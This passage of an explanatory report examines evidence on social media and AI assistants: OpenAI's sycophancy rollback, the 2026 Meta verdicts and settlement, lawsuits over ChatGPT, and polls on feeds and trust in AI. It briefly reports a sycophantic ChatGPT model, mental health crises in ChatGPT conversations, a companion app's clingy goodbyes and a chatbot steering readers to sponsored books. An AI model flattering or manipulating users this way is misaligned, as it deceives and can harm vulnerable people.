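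OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and published no figures from the split test, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the thumbs-up ratings. Experiments with simulated users make it plausible that the ratings contributed.

The company promised several changes:

- It would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when split tests looked good.
- It would test for sycophancy before releases and take hands-on testing more seriously.
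- It would let volunteers try some models early.
- It would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Sam Altman, its chief executive, thought the version that the company restored in April was also too sycophantic. GPT-5, which replaced it in August, validated users less, and some complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

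### The verdicts of March 2026

Lawsuits have made many internal documents public, and some of the cases have now reached juries. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. On 25 March 2026, the jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

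A US legal provision called Section 230 shields platforms from responsibility for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay. Meta and YouTube argued throughout the trial that the case still infringed that protection, and YouTube added that it isn't a social media platform. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Both companies appealed in July.

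A verdict in New Mexico came one day before the one in Los Angeles. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who welcomed both verdicts as the end of the industry's "free rein to addict and harm children".

### The states' trial and its settlement

The next large trial opened in federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026 and ended without a verdict. Twenty-nine states accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. Mosseri had begun to testify, and the states expected to call Zuckerberg, when the two sides announced a settlement on 26 August. It also covered many states that had sued separately. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal with the 29 states the same day. Meta denied all wrongdoing, according to Scientific American.

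The states value the settlement at about $17 billion over ten years. Meta (2026) values it at about $18 billion, but will pay 30% of that only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay matching sums. Even the full amount would be a yearly average of less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

The changes to the apps may matter more. Users under 18 will get a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. They will be able to choose a feed without personalised ranking. Like counts, which Instagram made optional in 2021, will be hidden for them as standard. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes hiding like counts as a ban,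 whereas Meta calls it a default.

These changes could produce better evidence than the trial would have. They apply in the states that signed, which don't include Florida or New Mexico. Unless Meta extends them to everyone, researchers could compare teenagers in states that signed with those in states that didn't, before and after the changes. Most of a teenager's classmates would face the same limits, so the comparison could pick up effects that experiments on scattered individuals miss. But it couldn't show which change was responsible, and teenagers may move to TikTok. Meta has also agreed to share data from consenting users with a new research foundation.

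The settlement leaves thousands of suits by individuals and school districts in place, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). About 1,200 districts are making similar claims. Breathitt County in Kentucky, the first to get a trial date, settled before trial with all four companies it had sued, according to The Star's *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026).

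### Suits against OpenAI

Assistant makers now face similar claims. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he died. Florida sued the company in June 2026 and eight other states sued in October, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't.

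Individual cases, however detailed and disturbing, don't show how common the harm is. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people. Some of them would have been ill anyway. To find out whether ChatGPT makes such crises more common, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

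### What a jury decides

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether two companies' negligence had harmed one woman, Kaley, not how their apps affect people on average. Because it was a civil case, the jury needed only to find her claims more likely true than not. The verdict is compatible with the small average effects in deactivation trials, since a small average could hide severe harm to a few people, but it doesn't show how many people are in her position.

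The states accused Meta of collecting young children's data without their parents' consent and of misleading the public about risks it knew of. Both claims could be true even if the average teenager is no worse off for using Instagram, so small average effects would not clear the company in court. Meta settled, so no jury has decided whether the claims are true.

### Documents chosen by one side

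Lawyers quote the documents that help their case. If a company ran 100 studies of a harmless feature, and each had a 5% chance of finding harm by accident, about five would find it. A complaint that quoted only those five would look damning. *Mountains of Evidence*, published on After Babel by a team that campaigns against children's use of social media, points to a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies made public through leaks and lawsuits. The catalogue would be much stronger evidence if outsiders knew how many other studies Meta had run and what they found.

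Short quotations can also leave out essential information. The Massachusetts complaint describes a design change that reduced teenagers' exposure to harmful posts but "came with a clear engagement cost". It doesn't give the size of either effect, so a reader can't judge whether rejecting the change was callous or reasonable.

Companies select their evidence too. After the 2021 leaks, Facebook objected in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) that journalists had taken its slides out of context. It noted that on 11 of 12 issues, teenage girls who struggled with the issue said Instagram made things better rather than worse. Those answers are the girls' guesses about cause and effect, which are weak evidence whichever side cites them. A company can also stop a study whose early results it dislikes, as the school districts allege Meta did with Project Mercury.

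Internal documents are more reliable as evidence of what staff believed and why executives made a decision than of how much harm a feature does. An email that cites lost revenue shows that someone considered revenue, even if a lawyer selected the email. Estimating the harm requires the full results, including studies that neither side quoted.

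## Surveys of trust and satisfaction

Polls on feeds and assistants mostly find that people are uneasy about systems they use often. The answers depend heavily on the wording, but pollsters usually publish their questions, so readers can judge a poll for themselves. Lawyers and companies, by contrast, choose which internal studies to quote. Polls can't establish whether a system deserves the trust people place in it.

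### Which feed people say they want

Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. But among the heaviest users of social media, 44% prefer the algorithm and 38% prefer chronological order.

Ranking may serve heavy users better. The platform has more data on them, and someone who follows 800 accounts gains more from having posts sorted than someone who follows 40. Heavy users may also have got used to ranking. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian article on YouGov's findings, suggests that the most frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to appreciate it.

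But the same pattern could appear even if nobody's feed improved and nobody's tastes changed. Suppose 100 people join a platform and half of them like ranked feeds. If 20 of those 50 become heavy users and only 10 of the others do, heavy users will favour ranking two to one. Age could also contribute, since older people are keener on chronological order and tend to use social media less.

A single poll can't distinguish between these explanations. Polling the same people every year could show whether heavy users liked ranking before they became heavy users. It would be harder to tell whether people came to like ranking because it served them better or because they got used to it, since both would make them like it more as they used it more.

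### How the question changes the answer

Other surveys seem to contradict YouGov's result, mostly because they offered people different choices. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) reports a late-2022 survey of 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US. People vs Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender* (2024) reports a YouGov poll of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland that a campaign group commissioned. In an earlier American poll, YouGov's *Social Media Preferences*, people rated each kind of feed separately.

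| Survey | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, 2026 | Chronological against algorithmic feeds | 46% chronological, 26% algorithmic |
| YouGov, US, earlier | Whether each kind of feed is good | 76% for chronological, 48% for algorithmic |
| Six countries, 2022 | Two personalised feeds and a random one | 56% personalised, 19% random, 25% didn't know |
| People vs Big Tech, 2024 | Turning off feeds based on "behavioural profiling" | 61% in favour |

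The six-country survey described its only unpersonalised feed as content "presented randomly". People who want their friends' posts newest first may not want a random feed, so the 19% figure probably understates how many people would choose a chronological one.

The phrase "behavioural profiling" pushes answers in the opposite direction. Project DISCO, an industry-backed site, cites an EU-wide survey with wording more favourable to personalisation, in which only 23% opposed the idea that online services need people's data to personalise what they offer. The campaign's 61% also gives France, Germany and Ireland equal weight, although Germany has far more people than Ireland. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reports that 77% of Irish respondents wanted platforms to stop profiling by default. If they were answering the same question, support in France and Germany averaged about 53%.

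People can also hold several of these views at once. The two figures in the earlier American poll add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both kinds of feed good. The Lisbon Council's *Attitudes Towards Social Media Algorithms (2025)* found similarly mixed views among 12- to 17-year-olds in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain. Half saw practical benefits in algorithms, 57% said algorithms kept them online longer than they intended, and 68% wanted more control over their feeds.

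In the six-country survey, the odds of choosing the random feed fell by about 6% with each extra day of use per week, after adjusting for age, attitudes and several other differences. Age is therefore unlikely to be the only reason heavy users like ranking.

A German-language news report from August 2026, pressetext's *Algorithmen sozialer Medien ärgern viele Nutzer* ("Social media algorithms annoy many users"), describes Epstein and colleagues' audit of X. The headline reads like a poll result, but the audit measured clashes of values, not annoyance.

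In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a poll of 2,177 American adult citizens in February and March, 35% said the overall effect of social media on their own lives had been positive, and 30% said it had been negative. For AI, the figures were 30% and 26%. Smartphones were rated much better, at 65% and 13%, although people do much of their social media scrolling on them. Like the teenage girls' answers in Facebook's research, these answers are only guesses about cause and effect.

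### How many people trust AI answers

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,166 American adults in August 2026. The table combines figures from *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026), *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) and a newsletter, Plainspoke (2026).

| American adults | 2025 | 2026 |
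|---|---|---|
| See AI summaries in search results often or extremely often | 45% | 59% |
| Trust the summaries at least some (among people who have seen them) | 53% | 58% |
| Get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 9% | 15% |

Trust in the summaries is widespread but weak. "At least some" trust is a low standard. Only 25% of people who had seen the summaries called them extremely or very useful, and another 51% called them somewhat useful.

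Opinions of the industry are worse. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February, 49% used chatbots, 40% expected AI to harm society and 59% distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly. These totals don't show how many people both use chatbots and distrust the companies, which could be as few as 8% of adults.

The Next Web quotes Pew's Jeffrey Gottfried as saying of Americans and AI, "They may use it, but they're still highly skeptical of it". Differences by age support this view. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. Yet in the August survey, 76% of adults under 30 saw AI summaries often, compared with 33% of those 65 and over.

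### Why people use what they don't fully trust

Convenience partly explains why people use platforms they don't fully trust. In an eight-country survey reported by Ejaz (2024), many people got political news from platforms while doubting what they saw there. They worried about misinformation, bias and privacy, but valued easy access to information and staying in touch with friends and family. People can reasonably accept less accuracy in exchange for a quick answer, especially if little depends on it.

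People have little choice about some of their use. A search engine puts its AI summary on the results page whether or not the user asks for it, so the rise from 45% to 59% mainly measures what people encounter. Eddy notes that the rise could reflect more summaries, more people noticing them, or both. Social media users face a different constraint, because leaving means losing touch with friends who stay.

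People also trust assistants with some tasks and not others. In *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, Van Green (2026) reports that only 8% of American adults were asking chatbots about the 2026 elections and 1% name chatbots as their preferred source of news. Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found Americans open to AI for tasks from scheduling to diagnosis, but generally only if a human reviews its work. Someone might ask an assistant for a quiz on rivers, which they can check in a minute, but never ask it about their pension. A general survey question about trust in AI would miss this distinction, as well as the difference between trusting a chatbot to perform well and trusting its maker to act morally.

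### What lowers trust

Learning how a feed works can make people more wary of it. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* cites research that found fewer than half of users in Germany, the UK and the US knew that algorithms curated their feeds. In the paper's own survey, each extra point of awareness on a five-point scale was associated with 17% higher odds of choosing the random feed. Awareness may not be the cause, since people who already dislike a feed have more reason to find out how it works. The paper also cites findings that users trusted a recommender less after learning that it had used their personal data.

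Concern about the harms of social media was not associated with choosing the random feed, once the researchers adjusted for other attitudes. Dislike of recommendations predicted that choice much better. People who were one point more positive about recommendations had less than half the odds of choosing the random feed. This follows from the paper's odds ratio of 0.43, although its text states the relationship backwards. So people may think social media is bad for society without wanting to change their own feed.

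People also tend to dislike discovering that AI was involved in something. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025) reports reactions to seven imagined discoveries of this kind. Reactions to all seven leaned negative, though many people had no opinion either way. A reaction to an imagined discovery may not last or change what anyone does. In the experiments on sycophantic advice, people who were told that an AI had written a reply trusted it less, but the reply swayed them just as much.

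People who notice errors in news from chatbots don't necessarily stop using them. Of the Americans who ever get news from chatbots, 57% say they at least sometimes see information they think is inaccurate. But anyone who stopped getting news from chatbots after a bad mistake would now be among the 65% of Americans who never do, so we can't tell from the 57% how much errors reduce trust.

Trust in AI summaries may have grown with exposure. It rose from 53% in 2025 to 58% in 2026, while the share of adults who had seen a summary rose from about 74% to 83%. These results are snapshots, so newcomers could account for part of the rise in trust, but nearly all of them would have had to trust the summaries to account for the full rise if everyone else's opinion stayed the same. Unless sampling error explains much of the rise, some people probably became more trusting.

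Feeling manipulated can have a stronger effect. For example, clingier replies to a goodbye made people more inclined to quit a companion app. However, manipulation lowers trust only if people notice it, and when a chatbot steered readers towards sponsored books, most reported no bias.

### Whether the trust is deserved

Pew didn't check whether the summaries people trusted were correct. Trust could have risen because the summaries improved, because they only got better at sounding right, or because people stopped checking them.

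Reports of errors are just as hard to interpret. People can mistake accurate but unwelcome news for an error, and they can't report the errors they miss. Of those who get news from chatbots, 29% find it easy to tell what is true, 36% find it difficult and 34% aren't sure. A chatbot with well-informed users could therefore get more complaints than a less accurate one with less informed users.

A better test would give people a mixture of right and wrong answers and record which ones they act on. If they accepted 90% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones, their trust would be high but would do almost nothing to protect them from errors. If they accepted 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, they would rely on the system less but benefit from it more safely.

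### Australia gives users a choice of feed

Public unease about feeds has influenced the law in Australia. In December 2025, the campaign group Teach Us Consent asked the government to make recommendation algorithms opt-in, and more than 15,000 people pledged their support. Anika Wells, the communications minister, claimed in an Australian Government interview transcript that Australians were "clamouring for more choice" over their feeds. The government published a draft law in September 2026, and parliament passed it on 25 November. Companies that break it can be fined up to 5% of their global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).

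Under the "My Feed, My Way" part of the law, platforms must notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed. Albanese and Wells explain in *My feed, My Way* that one option includes personalised recommendations and the other shows the friends and creators a user follows. The choice is for people over 16, since Australia already bans younger children from social media.

This is a choice rather than a default, and it may not be chronological, although some coverage calls it a chronological default. The government describes it as a "neutral choice", according to Michael West Media's *Big questions remain over proposed digital duty of care*. The government's announcement doesn't specify the order of posts in the following feed, so a platform might still be able to rank them.

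Polls are a poor guide to how many Australians will choose the following feed. Among people who expressed a preference, 64% chose the chronological feed in YouGov's American poll and 26% chose the random one in the six-country survey. Neither included Australia. Lisa Harrison of Flinders University cites the six-country result in Scimex's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws* to argue that few people may switch. She dates the survey to 2025, but people answered it in 2022, and the random feed it offered was less appealing than a feed full of friends' posts.

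Harrison says that users in Europe who try the unpersonalised feeds available there since 2023 gradually return to personalised ones. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports that Meta and other companies have long argued that users claim to prefer chronological feeds but engage with them less. However, those users may have wanted to spend less time on the app.

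The notification's design could matter as much as public opinion, as the default setting did when Instagram let people hide like counts. A compulsory question avoids setting a default, but its wording and button colours could still favour one answer. Caitlin McGrane of RMIT University compares the notification to cookie pop-ups, which annoy people and give an "illusion of control".

Teach Us Consent is now campaigning for a similar choice in the UK. It commissioned a poll of 1,966 British adults, and 90% were worried about algorithms recommending content that harms children's mental health (Channel 4 News, *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?*, 2026). The poll is strong evidence of concern for children, but not of what adults want in their own feeds.

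Australia could provide better evidence if platforms publish how many people choose each feed and how many switch back, and if researchers ask both groups whether they are glad of their choice. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports that the law takes effect after 12 months. The opposition has promised to repeal it if it wins the 2028 election, so researchers may have only about a year to collect this evidence.
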